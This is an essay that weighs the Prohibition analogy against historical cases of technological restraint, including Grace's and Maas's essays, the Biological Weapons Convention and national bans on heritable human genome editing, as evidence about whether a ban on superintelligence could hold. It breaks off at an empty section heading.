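# Historical cases of technological restraint cited against the Prohibition analogy for AI bans

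## The Prohibition argument and the historical replies of Katja Grace and Matthijs Maas

Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that its developers could have pursued. States have agreed to give up biological weapons and to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and most scientists refrain from editing human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. These cases are now cited in the debate over frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, which need very large amounts of computing power to train. Opponents of a ban on frontier AI usually point instead to bans on alcohol and drugs. The United States outlawed the alcohol trade from January 1920 to December 1933, and most countries still outlaw heroin and cocaine, yet people kept drinking and taking drugs, and criminals supplied them. The Prohibition argument is that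 a ban on frontier AI would fail in the same way, by driving the activity underground.

Most current proposals for AI bans target superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control and "strong public buy-in", in the wording reprinted by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence*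 (2026).

### Five predictions

The strongest form of the Prohibition argument consists of five predictions about what happens after a ban: demand persists, many small producers meet it, those producers can hide, production moves to places with laxer rules, and products become more potent.

A ban restricts supply without changing demand. Scarcity tends to raise the price, which rewards anyone still willing to sell, so when police break up one supplier, selling becomes more profitable for the next. Small producers can fill the gap if the product is easy to make. Alcohol needs sugar, yeast and a vessel, and a still fits in a cellar. *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), a British editorial on the American experiment, reported complaints that home-brewing and illicit stills were "rampant in the land" and that drinkers paid outrageous prices for harmful spirits. It also reported the other side's reply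 that asylums held fewer patients and prohibition candidates kept winning elections. The editorial is good evidence of what people alleged at the time, but not of how much they drank.

Production can also move across a border. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* recounts how cheap and very strong crystal methamphetamine from Mexico displaced the American-made drug during the 2010s. The tendency of banned substances to become stronger is called the "Iron Law of Prohibition", a term Mark Thornton used in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A smuggler's costs and risks grow with the bulk of the load, so smugglers favour products that are stronger for their volume, such as spirits over beer and fentanyl over heroin. In British Columbia, fentanyl has been detected in over 85 percent of people killed by toxic drugs since 2018, and *Fentanyl concentrations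 in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* treats its replacement of heroin as a prime example of the Iron Law.

The closest AI equivalent to the potency of alcohol is capability per unit of computing power. If inspectors look for large collections of chips, a hidden laboratory has a strong incentive to find algorithms that need fewer of them.

### How far drinking fell

Because there are no reliable sales figures for illegal alcohol, economists have inferred consumption from records of deaths, mental illness and crime. The best estimate, published in 1991, is that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. It was virtually the same just after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. This slow recovery is hard to reconcile with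 the popular story that the country drank freely throughout Prohibition and repeal merely made drinking legal.

It is unclear how much of the fall in drinking Prohibition caused, since drinking was already in decline before the ban, as Thornton pointed out. Jeffrey Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking. He offered three possible reasons: drinkers may have cared little about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as forbidden fruit, or prices may not have risen much because black-market sellers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations. Miron found some support in the data for the third explanation, but it applies poorly to AI, because an illegal laboratory would save the cost of complying with safety rules but still have to pay for chips and electricity.

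Historians of alcohol policy give a more mixed verdict than economists like Thornton. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* calls Prohibition "both a success and a failure" because problem drinking, deaths from liver cirrhosis and arrests for public drunkenness all fell in the early years, but many Americans found the loss of personal freedom intolerable. On this account, voters ended a policy that was partly working. Whether a partial fall counts as success depends on the type of harm. Cirrhosis falls roughly in step with drinking, so a country gains something from every drinker who stops. Partial compliance with a ban on superintelligence would not bring similar gains if one successful violator were enough to cause the catastrophe.

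### The argument applied to AI

Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), a blog post by an educator and former debate coach, contains a fairly complete version of the Prohibition argument. The post sets out the usual cases for banning and for regulating generative AI. In the case for regulation, Taggart asks whether criminalising narcotics has stemmed the flow of drugs, and answers that any such law creates black markets and results in people being punished for carrying on. Taggart adds that enforcement would have to be draconian, that other countries would not follow, and that "You can't name a ban that successfully stops a behavior". Taggart warned readers not to take either case as a personal view, and deliberately cited no evidence for them.

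Taggart gives a personal conclusion separately, near the end of the post. Taggart dislikes the technology and wishes it could be disinvented, but thinks people will build and use language models regardless of bans, and suspects that data-centre construction would move elsewhere. Taggart recommends rejecting generative AI personally, letting organisations ban or regulate it, and having states regulate it. The disclaimer therefore applies to the debating brief, but Taggart still accepts one of the brief's premises, that a ban would not prevent development. Taggart is writing about everyday generative AI, which already has users, and says little about systems that nobody has yet built.

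In 2023, opponents of a pause on frontier AI forecast its effects in more detail. They predicted that illegal labs inside the pausing countries would evade detection by training their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not paused. The least safety-conscious researchers would move to foreign companies or work for them from home. Governments outside the pause would court the investment, and enforcement would weaken as chips became cheaper. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, and at that rate it would grow sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. Most of these predictions follow from the forecasters' stated assumption that the pause would not be international. Remote training, for example, requires a foreign country willing to host the hardware. They thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, and feared that the global authority needed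 to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

Later proposals drew similar warnings. According to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, a coalition of technology leaders and scholars argued that a ban would drive research underground or to less trustworthy states. Some advocates of a ban partly agree. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book urging a halt to superintelligence, acknowledges that researchers might form an underground network to share results, and that controls would become onerous and fail sooner if ordinary consumer hardware were ever enough to train powerful AI. It therefore proposes restricting research into more efficient algorithms as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that companies and smaller groups keep publishing efficient methods for distributed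 training, which spreads the work over many sites. The predictions that producers would be numerous and easily hidden fit frontier AI poorly for now, because chip manufacturing is complex and concentrated, but both could become more accurate.

The demand prediction depends on what a law forbids. Nobody uses superintelligence yet, but Del Schlangen noted in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the Sanders–Casar bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, and that the sponsors say today's models already have that capacity. A ban that broad would take away something companies already own and use, as Prohibition did.

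### Grace on the weakness of economic pressure

The historical reply comes largely from two 2022 essays. They answer the wider claim that technology follows an inevitable path and that trying to hold any of it back is futile, and neither mentions alcohol Prohibition or the war on drugs.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, began with machines that nobody builds because they are useless. She put dangerous superintelligence in that class, provided its makers understand that it would ruin them too. This bears on the first of the five predictions because a drinker in 1925 got what he paid for, while on Grace's view the buyer of an uncontrollable superintelligence would not. She allowed that developers might be stubbornly wrong about the danger, or might profit before the harm occurred, so she then turned to technologies that are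 plainly valuable.

Grace's list of technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. Some were slowed by formal rules and others by little more than disapproval. She also cited technologies that moved slowly even though nobody opposed them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace took this as evidence that economic pressure is finite and often weak. She suspected that people who discuss AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so see a regulation that misses some projects as worthless.

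One entry reads only "Recreational drug development". It is relevant because drug law may fail to stop people using drugs and still slow the invention of new ones, a distinction the Prohibition argument overlooks. No large pharmaceutical company openly runs trials to find a better recreational drug. Some evidence from Britain and Germany is also consistent with this distinction. Both countries passed laws against new psychoactive substances as a class, where older laws had named drugs one by one. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* reports that detections of the new drugs then fell markedly in Germany, and that users in both countries appear to have gone back to older drugs. In Britain they returned especially to cocaine, and deaths involving it then rose sharply. However, illicit chemists invented many of the new drugs to get around lists of banned substances, and fentanyl spread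 under prohibition. The entry is therefore better evidence that bans can slow open, well-funded research, which is how companies build frontier AI today, than that they can slow clandestine chemistry.

Grace also argues that coordination does not need a treaty. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because they can each see that it is a bad idea. Many people find Victorian clothes handsome, but few wear them in the street because it is not customary. Norms about acceptable speech persist partly because people fear blame for failing to enforce them. In the same way, many countries could adopt similar regulation at once if each had its own reasons to worry.

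She supported this with a simple two-player game. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In a second version, any building destroys everything, and the destruction takes ten units from each player. In a third, the probability of destruction is one half. The payoffs are as follows, with the builder's first where only one player builds.

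| | Arms race | Certain destruction | Destruction with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One builds | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, building is always the better choice. If there is instead a one-half chance of destruction, each player does best to copy the other, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. If *p* is the probability of destruction, building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, which beats doing nothing only when *p* is below 0.45. If the other side builds, joining in yields −1 − 10*p* and abstaining yields −10, so joining is better until *p* reaches 0.9. Grace stressed that the numbers are invented. Even so, the model shows the weakest assumption behind the prediction that production will move abroad, which is that a foreign government will think the danger is fairly low or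 expect others to build anyway. Governments that disagree about *p* could easily end up in a race, and the game alone doesn't provide a way to settle the disagreement.

One objection in Grace's notes resembles the Prohibition argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that because graphics chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, restraint by the leading actors only delays when weaker ones can build the same thing. Grace replied that delay is worthwhile because even one extra year allows for more safety research and for changes in politics and public opinion. Her argument supports an imperfectly enforced ban only if people use the extra time. She tentatively favoured slowing AI in the near term.

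### Maas on paths untaken

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, a forum of legal scholars, covers a broader range of history. He distinguished delay from abandonment and gave six kinds of cause for delay. Sometimes nobody saw the opportunity, as with the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after weavers had worked for five thousand years without it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The other causes were local taste, government policy (such as the Tokugawa shoguns' restriction of firearms in Japan), bureaucratic infighting, and earlier investments that drew money elsewhere, as when hardware suited to other approaches held back neural networks.

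The abandoned projects are mostly military or run by states. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, stayed on the drawing board. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and states dropped the majority of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early form of internet. In online comments Maas described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, with his own subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it carries over to advanced AI, and said that many of them still needed much further analysis. He returned to the case studies in a podcast episode, *Can we pause AI Development?*

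The essay's most original claim is that historians undercount restraint. Maas argued that new weapons and failed treaties are conspicuous, whereas a technology that nobody built gets a footnote at most. When historians do find a case of restraint, he argued, they tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

Maas acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Single countries or institutions found restraint easier when a technology needed long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI, he wrote, has these features weakly or not at all, and it also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. Public dislike of AI may have grown since 2022, but companies now sell each new model as they build it, so AI is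 even less like the technologies that made no money during development.

### What a list of cases can prove

Grace and Maas looked for cases of successful restraint, so their collections can't show how often bans hold. Estimating that would require counting all serious attempts at restraint, including the failed ones. The two collections also aren't independent, since Grace credits Maas's spreadsheet with some of the inspiration for hers. The Prohibition argument has the opposite selection problem, because the bans on alcohol and narcotics are famous for having gone badly. The collections still refute the claim that no ban has ever worked, since they contain several counterexamples.

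Maas's point about forgotten technologies suggests that the count of restraints is too low, but the count may also wrongly include technologies that people dropped because they did not work, and it is hard to tell which error applies in a given case. Electric cars are an example. Maas listed them as a cultural delay: they held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it, on his account, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. One critic found this deeply implausible and pointed to batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. A defender answered that the two explanations overlap, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand crank, and that more demand might have paid for better batteries sooner. The critic's argument is stronger, because electric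 cars came back once lithium-ion batteries had improved, as one would expect if range had been the main obstacle.

Many other entries are not strictly restraint. The weavers who missed the flying shuttle did not decide against it, and cost overruns or a quarrel between ministries are weak evidence about whether a ban would hold. Maas himself found genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure behind only "a few cases". The lists also mix short halts with long ones. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA research in 1974 but soon resumed it under guidelines, whereas nuclear power in the United States stalled for decades. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses that stall, from 1978 to 2023, to argue that a society can hold back a major technology without becoming a police state. The example is evidence against the fear that restraint within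 one country would lead to tyranny, but it is less informative about policing a worldwide ban.

Restraint can also last and do great harm. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of these deaths an earlier vaccine would have prevented, or whether the trials would have produced one. Few people would want to repeat this case, but it is among the strongest on her list as evidence that a rule can stop research for thirty years.

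## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The American rule on strep A trials held because a regulator could refuse permission to anyone who asked, but no regulator has that power over states. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a good test of whether a ban can hold between states, since nearly every state has joined it and nobody inspects the members.

### From Nixon's renunciation to a treaty

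On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. His *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) presented the decision as one of several "major initiatives in the disarmament field". Both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but continued to research defences.

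According to the State Department's official history, the announcement was meant to pave the way for two treaties. One was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the Senate had never ratified and which prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The other was a new convention banning their possession. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN disarmament office. Members of the treaty undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and to help nobody else get them. The treaty has no end date, but a member may withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests.

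Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, explains that the ban depends on what a state intends. It covers agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but not to fill a weapon. Members also have a right to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful work, so they did not have to give up biotechnology to join.

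The treaty now has 189 members. Comoros and Kiribati are the newest, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the treaty's small secretariat. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, and it broke the treaty from the start. Soon after signing, Soviet leaders enlarged their weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of seemingly civilian institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

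In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American scientists who investigated there in the early 1990s found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, a pattern that tainted meat would not easily explain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive biological weapons work at Sverdlovsk. He also admitted that the Soviet Union had kept its programme going throughout the Cold War, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. Ward recounts that Russian delegates nevertheless blamed tainted meat again in later treaty talks.

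For thirteen years, other governments correctly suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating but could do little about it. Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto on the Council.

### How the inspection talks failed

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no formal system for verifying that members comply. Its drafters left that task to each member's own intelligence services. Members have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and past weapons work since 1987, but as of September 2025 no more than 113 had reported for any single year. The BWC has a support unit of four people rather than an international organisation like the one that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

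In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations on a stronger system because it thought no international body could verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared this doubt but concluded that more openness might still deter cheating, and talks on a protocol, a supplementary treaty, began in 1995. According to Ward, the talks' mandate doomed them because it required consensus on every decision, and some of the participating governments were themselves suspected of cheating. Russia proposed threshold quantities below which a laboratory would count as innocent, and wanted to exclude evidence from defectors. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an attempt to let a panel of experts overrule national export controls.

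The United States ended the talks on 25 July 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, its negotiator, Mahley (2001), argued that the chemical treaty was the wrong model. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories, so inspectors can list every factory and treat an unlisted one as suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Mahley argued that inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random sample of sites, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat, and that their visits might expose trade secrets and defensive research.

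Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, point out that speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision. Ward thinks the talks would have reached an impasse anyway. This view has some support, because Mahley quoted another delegation demanding that same week that parallel export controls be dissolved. Still, most delegations seemed ready to try to settle, and the American refusal stopped them. Mahley's case is strong against anyone who hoped inspectors would catch every violator, but weaker against the Clinton administration's more modest hope of making violations riskier.

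### Verification back on the table

Members did not seriously reopen the question until 2022, when they created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, including verification. They urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found no further action by that December. Fluegel saw the speech as a political opening but did not expect AI to solve the verification problem, and reported that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible because an observer cannot readily tell legitimate research from a covert programme.

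The group's session in February 2026 made modest progress. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), an observer's account, reported that after the August session the secretariat counted 93.5 percent of the draft report as agreed or provisionally agreed. That figure overstates the progress, because the passages on verification only outline what future discussions might cover, and adopting them would lead to more talks without establishing inspections. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that controls on transfers of materials and technology remained deeply contested. Italy's ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding".

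The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish a report for the treaty's review conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates in a message that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### How much the ban achieved

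At least seven states ran offensive programmes before the treaty: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. There is good public evidence of three programmes since 1975, in the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq, though Iraq had signed the treaty without ratifying it. Ward named China and Iran among other suspected cases, and Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* states that Russia and North Korea have active programmes. These counts are uncertain because they would miss a well-hidden programme. Some programmes also ended without the treaty. Britain had dropped its offensive work in the 1950s, and Nixon ended the American programme before the treaty existed.

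The evidence for a norm against open possession is better. No government today says it has biological weapons or claims a right to them, and no member has used the withdrawal clause. The Soviet Union could have left the treaty openly, but instead spent heavily on concealment and lied about a local disaster, which suggests that its leaders expected consequences if they were seen to break the ban. But the norm did little to restrain them in secret. Nearly all members appear to have complied, but the Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful, cheated for most of two decades.

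A hidden stock of biological weapons causes its worst harm only if someone uses it or lets it escape, and the harm from the Soviet violation was tragic but local. A ban on superintelligence, however, might fail after a single violation on that scale.

### Did states give up only what they did not want?

Perhaps the treaty was easy to keep because the weapons were not very useful. Grace raises this doubt about her own list, writing beside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that "maybe these just aren't useful". The opponents of a pause who in 2023 predicted illegal AI laboratories argued that the ban on chemical weapons does not support a global pause, because general AI would be the most useful invention ever made and would probably have more military value than even nuclear weapons. They therefore expected a race like the one for the atomic bomb.

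This partly explains the American decision. One of Nixon's stated reasons was that biological weapons were unpredictable. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal, so it still had another means of mass killing. Biological weapons are easier to develop and conceal than other weapons, which gave a country with nuclear weapons good reason to want nobody else to adopt them.

But "useless" is too strong a word for biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the American programme as reaching fruition, after 25 years of effort, just when Nixon ended it. Soviet leaders faced the same nuclear balance and still built the weapons in secret. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, also wanted biological ones. Governments disagreed about how useful the weapons were, and the treaty held best among those that thought they could do without them. This is awkward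 for advocates of an AI ban, since few governments think they can do without advanced AI.

Advocates of an AI ban can reply with Grace's point that a system nobody can control is useless to its maker. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that governments that understood this would want a treaty for their own protection. But leaders would have to believe it before any AI disaster, without an accident like the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk as evidence.

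### When a state would prefer to comply

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, uses an example to show how much such beliefs matter. In it, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, perhaps because you trust your own engineers more, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

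Each side may do best to copy the other, as in Grace's game with a one-half chance of destruction. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if the other seems likely to leave. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a better position in the surviving world may not be worth that.

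Carlsmith gives only the risks, but a simple scale can show how much better it would have to be. Suppose a state values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a world its rival leads at *r*. Suppose it values the shared world that follows mutual restraint halfway between the last two, at (1 + *r*)/2.

| Outcome | Risk of extinction | Expected value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| It builds first | 50% | 0.5 |
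| The rival builds first | 60% | 0.4*r* |
| Neither rushes | 10% | 0.45(1 + *r*) |

If its rival holds back, a state does better to hold back too, as long as *r* is above one ninth. It would prefer to build alone only if it saw life under its rival as hardly better than extinction.

Now suppose that the state is unsure whether its rival is cheating. Assume that in an open race each side is equally likely to finish first and that racing adds no danger of its own. If *r* is 0.5, the state does best to comply until it thinks the chance of cheating is about 54 percent. If *r* is 0.2, because the state dreads its rival's rule, a 16 percent chance is enough to make it race. A state may race on a false suspicion. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had taken the American renunciation for a sham, although the Americans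 had in fact destroyed their stockpile. Carlsmith warns that expecting the other side to defect can be self-fulfilling in this way.

Misjudging the technology can do as much damage as misjudging the rival. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* imagines leaders who believe superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of bringing its maker wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Even if they thought waiting would cut that risk to 1 percent, they would hold back only if they valued a shared world at least 96 percent as much as one they led. Such leaders would probably race whatever the rival did, and inspections could not persuade them to stop. As Carlsmith notes, they might not even want a treaty that bound both sides.

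Inspections can help reduce suspicion, and frontier AI training is easier to inspect than biology. The biological treaty is the wrong precedent for verification because it has none, though If Anyone Builds It cites it alongside the nuclear and chemical treaties. Frontier training needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which makes it more like the chemical factories that Mahley thought inspectors could list. Research into better algorithms is more like biology, because it can be done in ordinary offices and much of it has harmless uses. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of verifiably restricting this research as one reason a decades-long halt would be hard to sustain.

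An AI treaty also could not copy the BWC's test of intent, because a well-meaning laboratory might lose control of what it built. It would need measurable limits, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, which inspectors could check more easily than intent. But Western delegates resisted Russia's proposed threshold quantities in the 1990s because a limit makes everything under it legal, including dangerous work designed to stay below it, and the same objection would apply to an AI treaty.

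## Heritable human genome editing, restrained by national laws and professional norms

A laboratory that can edit human embryos is about as hard for inspectors to identify as one that can grow anthrax. No worldwide treaty bans making gene-edited babies, yet only three are publicly known. In *Close the Gates*, an essay against building superhuman AI, Aguirre (2024) lists "human germ-line engineering" among the technologies that humanity could have pursued but chose not to.

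### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Most gene editing relies on CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists then try to steer how the cell repairs the cut. Doctors use CRISPR on somatic cells, the body cells that play no part in reproduction. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, and doctors in Philadelphia have since changed a single letter of DNA in a baby's liver cells, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) recounts. Patients don't pass such changes on to their children, but they can still pass on the original mutation.

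Heritable genome editing changes an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. One edit might therefore free a family line from a disease, but descendants would inherit a mistake too. Many rules allow scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory but not to use them to start a pregnancy.

### A patchwork of prohibitions

No binding global moratorium on heritable editing exists, though people often speak of one. The fullest count of national rules comes from Françoise Baylis and three colleagues, who surveyed 106 countries in 2020. One of them summarised the results in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Seventy-five countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none permitted it. Three had policies too unclear to classify,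 and 28 had no relevant policy. Countries were more divided on laboratory work on embryos, which eleven permitted and nineteen prohibited. The center campaigns against heritable editing and two of the four researchers worked there, but the four published the policy documents behind each classification so that others could check them.

The Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty on medicine and human rights that 29 European countries have joined, is the closest thing to an international ban on heritable editing. Germany, Canada and Australia have their own statutes against the practice, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024).

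The American ban is more fragile because it would lapse if Congress failed to renew it in any year. For about a decade, Congress has included a paragraph of roughly 100 words in each year's spending bill that stops the FDA from considering any trial involving edited embryos. This works as a ban because nobody may lawfully start a trial without going through the agency. A separate provision denies federal money to research that creates or destroys embryos, but private funding is still allowed. Patent holders also impose restrictions. The Broad Institute, which licenses several CRISPR tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for heritable editing.

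### The Asilomar model

Scientists had restrained themselves before. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that bacteria might acquire toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The pause lasted about seven months, until a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced it with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment and kept some experiments off limits.

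Researchers appear to have respected the pause, although no law enforced it. It lasted only a few months, and the leaders of the field who asked for it were giving up experiments of their own. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing tried something similar for embryos. They agreed that making edited children would be "irresponsible" until it was known to be safe, but one scientist later did it anyway.

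### He Jiankui

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that children would resist infection. His team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. They implanted edited embryos, and two women became pregnant.

The project came to light on 25 November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, when a journalist reported on documents in a Chinese clinical trial register. The same day, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, in online videos. Another woman later gave birth to the project's third child. HIV specialists immediately rejected the medical rationale, because doctors can already keep a father from infecting his children without editing their genes, as *Getting serious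 about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* explains.

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two collaborators received shorter terms. The charge was illegal medical practice, because none of the three was qualified to work as a doctor. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) notes that Chinese guidelines had forbidden such experiments since 2003 but set no specific penalty. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in December 2020.

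In March 2019 Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* reported that eighteen researchers from seven countries had called for a global moratorium. They included Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They wanted governments to voluntarily pledge not to approve any edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it had given public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement at home. According to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019), the plan was unlikely to stop rogue scientists, and its supporters hoped only for "major speed bumps". A five-year moratorium would have ended in 2024, and the international framework the researchers wanted still does not exist.

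### Start-ups and a second call for a moratorium

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists their proposed measures, including stronger national bans, no funding or academic credit for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force. The sponsors' members develop somatic treatments, and a scandal over edited babies could discredit the whole field. The sponsors therefore also have a commercial reason for caution, which probably makes the norm more durable.

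Meanwhile, companies were forming to pursue heritable editing. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced what NPR (2025) called the first company to declare publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It became Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 after its founders quarreled. According to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026), Tie then started Origin Genomics, which was testing its technique in cells in New York by that September. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has funded a rival, Preventive. A third start-up, Bootstrap Bio, advertises genes for height and intelligence. Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui, out of prison, has also vowed to resume work.

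On 1 June 2026, Dieter Egli of Columbia University and colleagues released a study of base editing in human embryos, a technique that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. When Egli's team tried ordinary CRISPR on embryos in 2020, the repair succeeded only about half the time, and some embryos lost a whole chromosome. Reason's *New embryo editing technique takes us a step closer to designing babies* (2026) reports that the new method changed the intended genes without that damage, though often in only some of an embryo's cells. Egli's study describes clinical use as "premature". The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026) responded with another call for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the case for waiting ten years in *Society is not ready to bet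 on embryo editing*. No further births have become public, and the American ban was still in force in late September.

### Why no black market is known

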